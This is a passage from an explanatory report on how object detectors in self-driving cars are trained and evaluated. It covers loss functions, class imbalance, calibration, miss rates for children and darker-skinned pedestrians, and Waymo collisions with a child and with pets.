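For each candidate, the class output produces one logit per class, a raw score that can be any number. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

probability of a class = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all classes

Suppose a three-class detector assigns a candidate the logits 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and 0.0 for vehicle, and the candidate is labelled pedestrian.

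| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| e^(logit) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The usual measure of error, or loss, is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gives the correct class. Here it is −ln(0.67), or about 0.41. The loss would be zero if the detector had given "pedestrian" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

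The gradient in the last row is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. For softmax with cross-entropy, it equals the probability minus the correct answer. The pedestrian gradient is negative and the other two are positive, so the loss falls when the pedestrian logit rises or either of the others falls.

Training can't change the logits directly, because they depend on the image and the weights. The program therefore works backwards through the network and calculates a gradient for every weight. In the simplest method, it then applies this rule to each one:

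new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a feature that responds to legs has a value of 0.5 for this candidate. The gradient for the weight linking it to the pedestrian logit is −0.33 × 0.5, or about −0.17. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.017. The gradient for the weight linking the same feature to the cyclist logit is 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, so that weight falls by 0.012. After these updates, the detector will assign a slightly higher probability to "pedestrian" when a candidate has legs.

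Real training uses smaller steps and averages over several examples. Ye and colleagues process eight samples at a time with a learning rate of at most 0.0002. Their update method, AdamW, also adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. They make 24 passes, called epochs, through the training set, which has 700 scenes of about 40 labelled moments each. This comes to roughly 84,000 updates.

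A wrong label moves the weights in the wrong direction, often by more than a correct label would move them in the right one. If an annotator had labelled this pedestrian a cyclist, the loss would be 1.41 and the gradients 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. This mistake would lower the pedestrian logit about twice as much as a correct label would raise it.

Many detectors, including RetinaNet, score each class separately by passing its logit through a sigmoid, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit)), instead of using softmax. The same three logits would give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which don't sum to one. Such a detector needs no "background" class, because it can report nothing when all the scores are low. Anyone who sets a confidence threshold needs to know which formula the detector uses, since "cyclist" scores 0.73 here but ranks second.

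### Training the box

The box output needs its own loss. The simplest, called L1, adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and annotated values. If a predicted box has the right size but is 10 pixels too far to the right, the L1 loss is 10, whether the object is a pedestrian 40 pixels wide or a lorry 200 pixels wide. But the pedestrian's box is much worse, because its IoU with the annotation is 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for the lorry's.

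A loss of 1 − IoU corrects this but has a weakness of its own. Once two boxes no longer touch, their IoU is 0 however far apart they are, so the loss gives no indication of which way the predicted box should move. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formula for generalised IoU, which adds a penalty for empty space:

loss = 1 − IoU + (area of C outside both boxes ÷ area of C)

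Here C is the smallest box that encloses both boxes. If the predicted pedestrian box is 60 pixels too far to the right, it is separated from the annotation by a 20-pixel gap, and the loss is 1.2. If it is 160 pixels too far, the loss is 1.6, so moving the box closer now reduces the loss. *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) reports that training with this formula can still be slow and proposes a faster alternative.

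Carion and colleagues add L1 and generalised IoU together, and several of DETR's successors do the same. PQR3D uses L1 alone on its three-dimensional boxes. It represents heading by its sine and cosine, so headings of 359° and 1°, which are almost the same direction, get similar values instead of differing by 358. The total training loss is the class loss plus the box loss, each multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. A candidate matched to background has no correct box, so it contributes only a class loss.

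### Rare classes and plentiful background

Common classes can outweigh rare ones during training. Suppose a training set has 99 adults for every child, and the images are too blurred for the network to tell them apart. The network must then give everyone the same probability q of being a child. The loss per 100 people is −99 ln(1 − q) − ln(q), which is lowest when q = 0.01, so the network will label everyone an adult. Better images of the same people would reduce the problem, because the network could then give the children a different probability.

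A class weight multiplies the loss for each example of a rare class. If the weight for children is w, the total loss is lowest when the network gives "child" a probability of q = w ÷ (99 + w). A weight of 99 raises this probability to 0.5, so the network rates child and adult as equally likely but still can't distinguish them. These probabilities no longer match how often children appear on real streets, which matters for calibration, discussed in the next section. Large weights also magnify labelling errors. Balancing children against cars in nuScenes would take a weight of about 239, so one adult mislabelled as a child would count as much as 239 cars.

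With resampling, the network trains more often on images that contain rare classes. Ye and colleagues note that a common resampling scheme, used by some earlier nuScenes detectors, makes an epoch about 4.5 times as long. The extra images are repeats, so if the dataset contains only two ambulances, the network may learn the details of those two vehicles. An image chosen for its wheelchair probably contains several cars as well, so resampling whole images can't balance the classes completely.

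Background is a much larger source of imbalance. RetinaNet scores about 100,000 template boxes per image, of which perhaps a few dozen match an object. Most of the others lie on plain road, sky or walls and are easy to reject, but their small losses add up. Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss to shrink the contribution of easy examples:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and γ is the focusing parameter. With γ = 0, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which reduces the pedestrian's loss in the earlier example from 0.41 to (1 − 0.67)² × 0.41, or about 0.046. The table shows the results of both formulas for an invented image.

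| | Total cross-entropy | Total focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 easy background boxes, p = 0.99 | 1,005 | 0.1 |
| 10 boxes on difficult objects, p = 0.2 | 16 | 10 |

The background accounts for more than 98% of the loss with cross-entropy and about 1% with focal loss. On COCO, Lin and colleagues' detector reached an average precision of 31.1 with the best fixed weighting of objects against background, and 34.0 with focal loss. The imbalance between background and objects may be even more serious in lidar data, according to *Focal Loss in 3D Object Detection* (2018), which applied the same formula to two lidar detectors. Two-stage detectors need focal loss less because their first stage discards most of the background.

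Focal loss is less suited to rare classes, because it weights examples by difficulty, and rare examples aren't always difficult. If the network has memorised the only two ambulances in its training set, it gives them high probabilities, and they add almost nothing to the focal loss. Focal loss also makes wrong labels more influential. With cross-entropy, the pedestrian mislabelled as a cyclist has about 3.5 times the loss of the same pedestrian with the right label, and with focal loss it has nearly 18 times the loss. Lin and colleagues point out that their formula does the opposite of robust losses, which reduce the influence of examples with large errors. A developer who uses focal loss therefore has more reason to check the labels of the examples with the highest loss.

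### Pre-training

Developers usually take a backbone already trained on a larger collection of images and continue training it, rather than starting with random weights. Two of PQR3D's backbones were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the driving images of nuImages.

Sathyam and Li describe two common methods of pre-training a network without labels. In contrastive learning, the network receives two altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar features while giving other photographs different ones. A masked autoencoder hides a large part of each image and learns to reconstruct it. To fill in the missing half of a bicycle, the network needs to learn something about the shape of bicycles.

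In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of pre-training while redesigning a DETR-style detector. Replacing its backbone with DINOv2, which was pre-trained on unlabelled images, raised average precision on COCO from 51.6 to 53.6. Further pre-training on Objects365, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, raised it to 54.3. They found DINOv2 especially useful for small datasets. A lower learning rate helped preserve what DINOv2 had learned, since large updates can overwrite it.

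A large pre-trained network may be too slow for a car, but a smaller one can learn from it through distillation. The small network trains to reproduce both the annotations and the large network's probabilities. Developers often even out these probabilities by first dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the logits from the earlier example give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. These numbers contain more information than the label "pedestrian", because they show that the person looked more like a cyclist than a vehicle. The small network also learns the large network's mistakes.

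Pre-training can make a rare class easier to learn from few examples, but it doesn't add classes to the detector's list. If "ladder" isn't on that list, the detector can't label an object as a ladder, even if the backbone responds strongly to ladders.

### Altered and synthetic images

Augmentation makes altered copies of the training images, for example by flipping, cropping, resizing or darkening them. The annotations have to change with the image, so a program that flips an image of a street from left to right must flip the boxes too. Carion and colleagues found that random crops raised DETR's average precision by about one point. For PQR3D, flipping the map view of the scene added 0.4 points, and the program had to change the camera geometry so that objects from earlier images still lined up with the current scene.

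Some alterations can train the network to make mistakes. Robinson and colleagues advise against turning images upside down when training a person detector for a car, because the detector might then mistake reflections in puddles for people. Left-to-right flips are safer, although they reverse the arrows on road signs and make traffic appear to drive on the other side of the road. If the network needs to distinguish left-turn arrows from right-turn arrows, the developer has to swap those labels when flipping the images or leave the images unflipped.

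Augmentation makes a detector less sensitive to changes such as an object's position or the lighting, but it doesn't add new objects to the training data. A hundred altered copies of one photo of a wheelchair still show the same wheelchair, probably from the same side.

Synthetic images can show scenes that the recordings lack. A simulator can place a child behind a parked van at dusk as often as the developer likes, and because the software placed the child, it can also draw an exact box around her without an annotator. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues describe synthetic data as one remedy for the shortage of data on rare, dangerous events. Sathyam and Li describe another method, 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene as many soft, coloured blobs and can quickly render it from new viewpoints. A developer could use it to show a recorded street as it would look from a car one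 lane over.

Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues warn that what a network learns from synthetic images still doesn't transfer easily to real roads. A simulated pedestrian may have unusually clean edges or skin that reflects light unrealistically, and the detector may learn to rely on those details. The validation set should therefore consist of real images, and the developer should compare detectors trained with and without the synthetic ones. If adding synthetic images doesn't improve validation results for a rare class, they may be unrealistic or unlike the cases the detector gets wrong. A simulator also contains only objects and events that someone thought to include, so it's unlikely to produce debris that nobody anticipated.

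### Signs that training has failed

During training, developers plot the loss on the training images and regularly run the current detector on the validation set.

Sometimes the network barely learns. Lin and colleagues' first attempt at training RetinaNet failed quickly because the large amount of background made the early updates unstable. They fixed this by setting the initial weights so that every template box started with only a 1% probability of containing an object. In another test, they weighted objects at 0.1 and background at 0.9 in the loss, and average precision was 0.0, probably because the detector had learned to classify everything as background. The training loss can be very low in such a case, since nearly all the boxes are background. An average over all classes can hide a similar failure in one rare class, so the validation results need a separate line for each class.

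If the loss levels off at a high value on both the training and validation sets, the network may be too small, the learning rate may be wrong, or the labels may contradict each other. Looking at the training images with the highest loss often shows which problem it is.

Overfitting means the network has learned details of the training images that don't hold elsewhere. The training loss keeps falling while the validation loss stops improving and then rises. For example, the training loss might fall from 0.40 to 0.10 while the validation loss drops to 0.45 and climbs back to 0.60. The validation loss may not rise if neighbouring frames from one drive are in both the training and validation sets. The usual remedies are to keep the weights from the epoch with the best validation result, use more augmentation or, best of all, add scenes from new places. Another ten frames from the same drives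 would help much less.

Developers can also overfit to the validation set by trying hundreds of settings and keeping the one that scores best on it. Robinson and colleagues suspect that this happened with D-FINE, a detector derived from RT-DETR and tuned extensively on COCO's validation images. Their results on 100 other datasets are mixed, although they say D-FINE did worse than RT-DETR there. The medium-sized D-FINE trailed RT-DETR by 0.2 points on a measure that accepts looser boxes and by 0.4 on small objects, but it led by 1.0 point overall, compared with 6.0 on COCO. Such a large drop in its lead is still a good reason to keep a separate test set and use it rarely.

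Converting a trained network to run on the car's computer can also make it less accurate. Engineers often store the network's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32 so that it runs faster. When Robinson and colleagues did this to D-FINE, its average precision fell from 55.1 to 0.5, and a change to the conversion code restored it to 55.0. A smaller loss would be easy to overlook, so developers should run the validation set again on the version that will go into the car.

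Reliance on background cues is harder to detect. If most pedestrians in the training images are on pavements and crossings, the stripes of a crossing help to predict a pedestrian, and training strengthens any feature that lowers the loss. A DETR-style detector can easily learn such associations because it can use the whole image for every box. They are often useful, for example when a person is half hidden, but they can lower the score for a girl who runs into the road between parked cars, away from the usual surroundings.

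The overall validation score may not reveal that a detector relies on a pedestrian's surroundings, since validation images from the same cities have pedestrians in the same places. Developers can divide the validation pedestrians by where they are standing and compare groups of similar size, distance and lighting. If the detector finds 95% of those on crossings but only 80% of those elsewhere in the road, it probably relies on the surroundings. Developers can also paint a pedestrian out of a crossing. If the detector still reports one, the surroundings alone were enough to trigger the detection. They can then paste the same person into an empty lane and see whether the confidence drops. The edit itself might affect the result, so it helps to paste the person onto a second crossing too and check that the detector still finds a pasted figure in familiar surroundings.

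## Measuring and tracing errors on familiar objects

Developers can test for one suspected weakness in a detector by pasting a pedestrian into an image of an empty lane. They measure how often the detector makes errors in ordinary traffic by running it on labelled test images and comparing its boxes with the annotations. Most published scores combine thousands of these comparisons into one number, which can hide the errors that matter most on the road.

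### Misses traded against false alarms

A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotation. A real object without a correct detection is a miss, and a detection without a matching object is a false alarm. Two ratios summarise the counts:

recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

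The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) point out in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* that there is no useful count of the places where a detector correctly reported nothing, because it could have drawn a box in any number of empty places. A claim that a detector is "99% accurate" therefore means little unless we know what the 99% is a share of.

Every detection has a confidence, and developers choose a threshold below which the software ignores it. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians.

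| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 940 | 800 |
| Pedestrians missed | 60 | 200 |
| False alarms | 400 | 40 |
| Recall | 94% | 80% |
| Precision | 70% | 95% |

The higher threshold removes 360 false alarms, but the classifier then misses 140 people it would have detected at the lower one. Most developers would prefer the lower threshold, although a car that brakes for hundreds of pedestrians who aren't there is also dangerous.

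Real detectors can miss far more. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall. The table gives miss rates for three of them: Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several steps; YOLOv12-X, a recent general-purpose detector; and ALFNet, a one-stage pedestrian detector.

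| Threshold | Cascade R-CNN | YOLOv12-X | ALFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 18.9% | 34.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 27.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 51.3% | 60.6% |

These figures need some care because the study doesn't count false alarms. With a threshold of 0, a detector could cover the image in boxes and miss nobody, so 1.2% isn't a miss rate a car could achieve in practice. A threshold of 0.5 also affects each detector differently. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until all three detectors gave the same number of false alarms per image, then compare the misses.

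Error counts also depend on how much overlap the test requires. In the previous section, a box 10 pixels to one side of a child had an IoU of 0.6. That box counts as a correct detection if the test requires 0.5, but as both a miss and a false alarm if it requires 0.75, even though the box shows almost exactly where the child is.

### Average precision

Average precision summarises a detector's results over all thresholds. The test program sorts the detections from most to least confident and goes down the list, calculating precision each time it reaches a correct one. Suppose an image has four pedestrians and the detector gives five detections, which in order of confidence are correct, correct, false, correct and false. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct detection, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, who contributes zero:

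average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69

Benchmarks smooth the precision values differently, but the principle is the same. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) describes three common versions of average precision. One requires an IoU of at least 0.5, another requires at least 0.75, and the third averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. "Mean average precision" usually means a further average over the classes. Names vary between papers, and Pathiraja and colleagues use "average precision" and "average recall" for the plain ratios above, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing two papers.

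A car runs with one threshold, or at most a few, at a time. Two detectors with the same average precision can have quite different miss rates at the threshold the car uses, so a developer should also ask for precision and recall at that threshold.

### The confusion matrix

For each kind of object, a confusion matrix compares what was really there (rows) with what the detector reported (columns). This one continues the example at the threshold of 0.3, with some cyclists and vehicles added.

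| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pedestrians | 940 | 22 | 3 | 35 |
| 100 cyclists | 18 | 76 | 1 | 5 |
| 5,000 vehicles | 12 | 4 | 4,884 | 100 |
| No object | 370 | 20 | 150 | – |

The matrix shows that, of the 60 missed pedestrians, the detector failed to detect 35 and gave 25 the wrong class. Of the 400 false pedestrian reports, 30 were of real cyclists or vehicles.

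The matrix also shows that the classifier labelled nearly a fifth of the cyclists as pedestrians. The cause could be too few cyclists in the training images, or annotators who disagreed about how to label people pushing bicycles. A developer can find out by looking at those 18 images.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To check this, developers group the detections by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Here are the 1,340 pedestrian detections from the example.

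| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 | 350 | 0.40 | 70 | 20% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 150 | 0.60 | 70 | 47% |
| 0.7–1.0 | 840 | 0.85 | 800 | 95% |

This detector is too confident about its weak detections and not confident enough about its strong ones. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

(350 × 0.20 + 150 × 0.13 + 840 × 0.10) ÷ 1,340 ≈ 0.13

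One way to correct the scores is to replace each one with the share of validation images in its score group that were classified correctly. A score of 0.85 becomes 0.95 if 95% of its group was correct. Another way is to divide all the logits by a temperature, as in distillation, chosen so that the scores best match the share correct. Dividing by a temperature changes the probabilities but not which class ranks first.

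Class weights distort calibration predictably. In the previous section's example, a weight of 99 raised the probability of "child" from 0.01 to 0.5, and dividing the odds by 99 restores the true figure. A developer may still want the car to react to a 1% chance of a child, but should make that choice in the planner, where it's visible.

Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration at night. Suppose detections with a confidence of 0.8 are right 84% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night, and there are five times as many by day. The pooled share is (5 × 84 + 60) ÷ 6 = 80%, which matches the confidence exactly. Confidence can also be misleading in fog. Pathiraja and colleagues found that in heavy simulated fog a detector could report pedestrians who weren't there with a confidence as high as 0.8. They propose reporting the average confidence of correct detections and of false alarms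 separately, which would make overconfident false alarms easier to notice.

Calibration also describes only the objects that the detector reports. The 35 pedestrians for whom it reported nothing have no confidence to check.

### Why averages mislead

Recall gives every pedestrian the same weight. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians are within 20 metres of the car. One detector misses 60 people, all more than 20 metres away. Another misses 40 people beyond 20 metres and 20 within it. Both have a recall of 94%, but the second misses a fifth of the people closest to the car. At 30 mph a car needs about 18 metres to stop, assuming half a second before it brakes and the hard braking rate used earlier for Santa Monica. The detector will probably have another chance to detect a distant pedestrian, but it may not have one for someone 15 metres away.

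Good results on frequent classes can hide poor results on rare ones in the same way. In the confusion matrix, the detector found and correctly named 5,900 of 6,100 objects, a recall of 96.7%, but recall for cyclists was only 76%. Averaging the three classes equally gives 89%, which gives more weight to the cyclists but can still hide a very poor result if there are many classes. A table with one row per class, split by distance, takes more space but is much harder to misread. It should include the number of objects in each row, since a recall of 70% from ten wheelchairs could easily have been 50% or 90% by chance.

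### Five misses in a row

A car captures many images of the same pedestrian, so a single miss usually does little harm. If a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. At ten images a second, five misses take half a second, during which a car at 17 mph travels almost four metres.

Misses are rarely independent. A woman in a dark coat on an unlit street is still wearing the coat a tenth of a second later. Suppose the detector misses 90% of pedestrians in only 2% of images each, and misses the other 10%, who are in dark clothing at night, in 82% of images. The average miss rate is still 10%:

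0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

The chance of five misses in a row is now very different:

0.9 × 0.02⁵ + 0.1 × 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.037

That is one sequence in 27, about 3,700 times the rate given by the first calculation, and nearly all of these sequences involve the people in dark clothing. Developers can avoid the mistake by measuring errors per person as well as per image. For each tracked pedestrian in the test drives, they can record the longest run of misses and the car's distance from the pedestrian when it first detected them.

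The same reasoning applies to adding sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 1%. Darkness affects the camera much more than the lidar, so the pair should do well at night, but a parked van blocks the view of both.

### Tracing misses to their causes

The first step with any miss is to check the annotation, because wrong or missing labels make correct detections count as errors. Differences in how datasets are labelled can do the same. Wilson and colleagues note that in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, a "person" box often includes an umbrella or a suitcase, while COCO has separate classes for those. A detector trained on COCO will draw a tighter box, which a strict overlap test may mark wrong.

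Developers then need to sort the pedestrians into groups and compare the miss rate in each, which means recording the same details for the pedestrians the detector found as for those it missed. A group can account for most of the misses just because it contains most of the pedestrians. If 60% of the misses happened at night, and 60% of all the pedestrians appeared at night, the detector missed pedestrians at the same rate at night as during the day, so darkness doesn't explain the misses.

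The evidence is strongest for occlusion, where something hides part of the person. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that pedestrians with a hidden hip, knee or ankle had a miss rate 21.1 percentage points higher on average than those with the same joint in view. The difference was 12.2 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. People with hidden ankles usually have hidden knees too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a single joint. They suggest, however, that detectors rely heavily on legs, which are the first part of the body that parked cars hide. The effect also varied widely between detectors, with a hidden knee adding about 7 points to the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN and about 34 to that of YOLOv12-X.

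Failing to detect a fully hidden person, such as the girl in Santa Monica before she emerged, is not a recognition error. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own analysis, a human driver would have hit her at 14 mph.

Small size is almost as clear a cause of errors. Wilson and colleagues tested a COCO-trained detector on the people in BDD100K's validation images. Its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 56.9 for all people, but above 91 for those whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, such as a box 71 pixels wide and 141 tall.

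The evidence on night and rain is more complicated than it looks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street images in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, and later published a revised version as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The table averages the detectors' miss rates for adults, using day and night figures from the 2023 version and weather figures from the revised one.

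| | Four pedestrian detectors | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 29% | 6% |
| Night | 63% | 10% |
| Dry | 28% | 4% |
| Rain | 50% | 5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that drops of water on the camera explain the misses in rain. But drops should affect every detector, and the four general-purpose detectors in the study, including Faster R-CNN, missed 8% of adults on average in both dry and rainy weather. The training images may explain the misses better. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that versions of three of the pedestrian detectors were trained on CityPersons, which Li and colleagues list as a daytime-only collection. The study had only 277 rainy images, too few to establish the cause.

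A simulator can change the weather while keeping everything else the same. Pathiraja and colleagues put the same types of pedestrian into the same simulated streets at five levels of fog. But simulated fog may not affect a camera exactly as real fog does.

Posture has a smaller effect than occlusion, though Khoshkdahan and colleagues found it in all eight detectors. At the same threshold of 0.25, people standing with straight legs close together had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with bent or spread legs. Detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. This is a problem for a car because someone crossing the road appears from the side. The differences remained among pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, so small images don't explain them. Rarity in the test images doesn't explain them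 either, since people with straight elbows were three times as common as people with bent ones and detectors still missed them more often.

None of these categories covers someone lying in the road. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. He told reporters that a Waymo car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet of her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler*). Waymo disputes that the car would have hit her. A fallen toddler is a good test case because her bounding box is low and may be wider than it is tall, though this incident isn't evidence of a missed detection, since the car did stop.

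New places are the hardest cause of error to isolate, because streets, cameras and labelling rules all change together. Waymo's researchers found a pronounced gap between cities, as described earlier. In the European images, ALFNet and two other detectors trained on CityPersons missed between 25% and 42% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25, more than the general-purpose YOLOv12-X. Cascade R-CNN, which learned from several large collections before CityPersons, missed 5.6%, which fits the idea that varied training data helps in unfamiliar cities. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested on EuroCity Persons images that other researchers use for training. Cascade R-CNN may already have learned from them, so anyone relying on the comparison should check.

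### Children and adults

Several of these causes apply to children. They are short, they are hidden more by parked cars, and they are rare in training sets. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brandao in which older detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

Li and colleagues made a larger comparison, with 19,524 adults and 591 children. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third helped settle disagreements. The study left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. In the revised version of the paper, the eight detectors missed about 44% of the children on average and about 24% of the adults. Every detector did worse on children. Faster R-CNN was one of the best overall but still had a large relative gap, missing 26% of the children and only about 5% of the adults.

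At night, the four pedestrian detectors missed 80% of the children, compared with 49% by day. The main set of night-time images has only 68 children, so the exact figure is uncertain. In rain, every published miss rate for children is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contain about 20 children.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, because both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small boxes. This explanation is plausible but incomplete without comparing children and adults whose boxes have the same height, while also allowing for distance. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as an adult 1.7 metres tall at 31 metres. If a detector begins to miss pedestrians at that height in pixels, it begins to miss the child 11 metres closer to the car than the adult.

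The researchers also repeated the test with fewer adults, down to a fifth of the original number. The gap remained, so the ratio of adults to children in the test set did not cause it. Developers would most like to know whether more children in the training images would help, but the test did not examine that.

### Skin tone

The evidence on skin tone is much weaker, and part of it has changed since publication. Wilson and colleagues had people sort pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter and darker skin, using a scale that dermatologists developed to predict sunburn. They tested eight detectors trained on COCO. At an IoU of 0.75, average precision was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At an IoU of 0.5, the figures were 92.0 and 91.4, respectively. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

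Nighttime images didn't explain the difference. At night, one detector did better on darker-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them, and only 100 in the whole validation set. Wilson and colleagues calculate that they would need about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people to confirm a gap of five points. When they gave darker-skinned people three times the weight in training, average precision at the strict overlap rose by 4.8 points for darker-skinned people and 3.6 for lighter-skinned people.

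The 2023 version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed, on average, 38.6% of darker-skinned people and 31.1% of lighter-skinned people, a gap of 7.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had exactly the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the revised version, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss fewer than 4% of darker-skinned people in dry weather, and the eight detectors miss an average of 25.9% of darker-skinned people and 25.5% of lighter-skinned people. The identical figures in the first version look like a processing error, so the 7.5-point gap is not reliable evidence about detectors.

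Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR in simulation and on FACET, a collection of 32,000 images with detailed skin-tone labels. They found that skin tone and body size affected detection, but the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene. A single figure for the skin-tone gap is therefore doubtful, even for one detector.

The detectors in these comparisons of age and skin tone all predate 2025 and used only camera images, so the results can't be carried over to a current robotaxi, particularly one that also has lidar. They are a good reason to run the same comparison on the current system, especially for children, because the gap between children and adults appeared in every detector and in both versions of the study.

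### Cats and dogs

Animals are familiar objects if the class list includes them, but they are among the hardest to classify. A single "animal" class has to cover a cat, a greyhound and a deer, as well as a dog that is sitting, running or curled up, and datasets such as nuScenes contain few examples. Pets also appear small in images. At a distance where an adult 1.7 metres tall is 100 pixels high, a cat 25 centimetres tall is about 15 pixels high. Li and colleagues excluded people under 50 pixels because annotators couldn't label their age and sex confidently.

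In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). A crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA (2025) doesn't name the cat, but the month, city and animal match. According to the report, the car was standing at the kerb at 11:40 pm while passengers got in. A cat came from the pavement and sat partly under the front right corner. Someone crouched near the front of the car and seemed to reach for the cat, which moved further underneath. The person stepped back, the car pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit the cat.

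The report doesn't state whether the sensors ever detected the cat. If they did, the software probably failed to keep track of it once it went under the car. If they didn't, the cat was probably too low and too close to the bodywork. Training on more pictures of cats might help a detector that missed this one, but it wouldn't make the software keep track of an animal the sensors could no longer detect.

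A month later, a Waymo car hit a small, unleashed dog in the Western Addition district on a Sunday at about 8 pm, and the company confirmed the collision to Mission Local. In the crash report from NHTSA's records (2025) that fits this case, the car was travelling at 20 mph and the "domestic animal" was in its lane. The report doesn't mention braking or steering, and it gives no cause. According to *Koppla husdjuren*, an article on the Swedish news site Dagens PS, the dog suffered serious hip injuries, and its owners reportedly had it put down because they couldn't afford the treatment.

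Dagens PS also reports that Waymo attributes both collisions to the animals appearing suddenly and from difficult angles. The angle was certainly difficult in KitKat's case, but "suddenly" fits less well, because the cat sat by the wheel while passengers boarded and a person tried to reach it.

Waymo's cars do react to some dogs. In August 2024, a small dog ran out between parked cars in San Francisco, and the car braked heavily before a front tyre touched it, according to the crash report in NHTSA's records (2024). In June 2026, another dog came out between parked cars, and the car had begun to slow and steer away before the collision, according to NHTSA (2026). Both look like cases of occlusion. The November report mentions no such reaction, which would fit a missed detection, a late one, or a detection that the planner didn't act on, and only the car's internal records could show which.

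In October 2026, Elon Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*). Musk is a competitor, and a handful of collisions can't show which company's detector is better without the number of miles each fleet drives at night. Dagens PS notes that Tesla's robotaxis stop running at 11 pm, and KitKat died at 11:40 pm. Musk has also said that his own engineers face the problem of avoiding grey kittens on grey asphalt in the dark.

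## What the classifier does with an object it has never seen

More training images may help a detector that misses grey kittens, if it has a class for animals. Some detectors have no class for a ball or a riderless skateboard. They may fail to detect the object, label it as the closest class they have, or change their output from one image to the next.

### Three outcomes for a skateboard

Training encourages the detector to report nothing when it meets an unfamiliar object, because unlabelled objects in the training images count as background, as Joseph notes in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021). The detector can miss an unfamiliar object, such as a skateboard, at several points. In a two-stage detector, the first stage may not propose a region around the skateboard, or the second stage may classify the region as background. If the skateboard gets a modest score for some class,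 the confidence threshold may still remove it. Lowering the threshold can recover a low-scoring skateboard, but not one for which the detector never proposed a region.

If a region containing an unfamiliar object, such as a skateboard, reaches the class output, the object's features may raise the score of a known class that shares them. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han, 2022) gives the example of Faster R-CNN labelling a zebra as a horse with high confidence because its training classes included horses but not zebras. The nearest class for a skateboard is harder to guess. In many training images, the skateboard is at the bottom of a box that encloses its rider, so a skateboard alone may raise the score for "pedestrian" or "cyclist".

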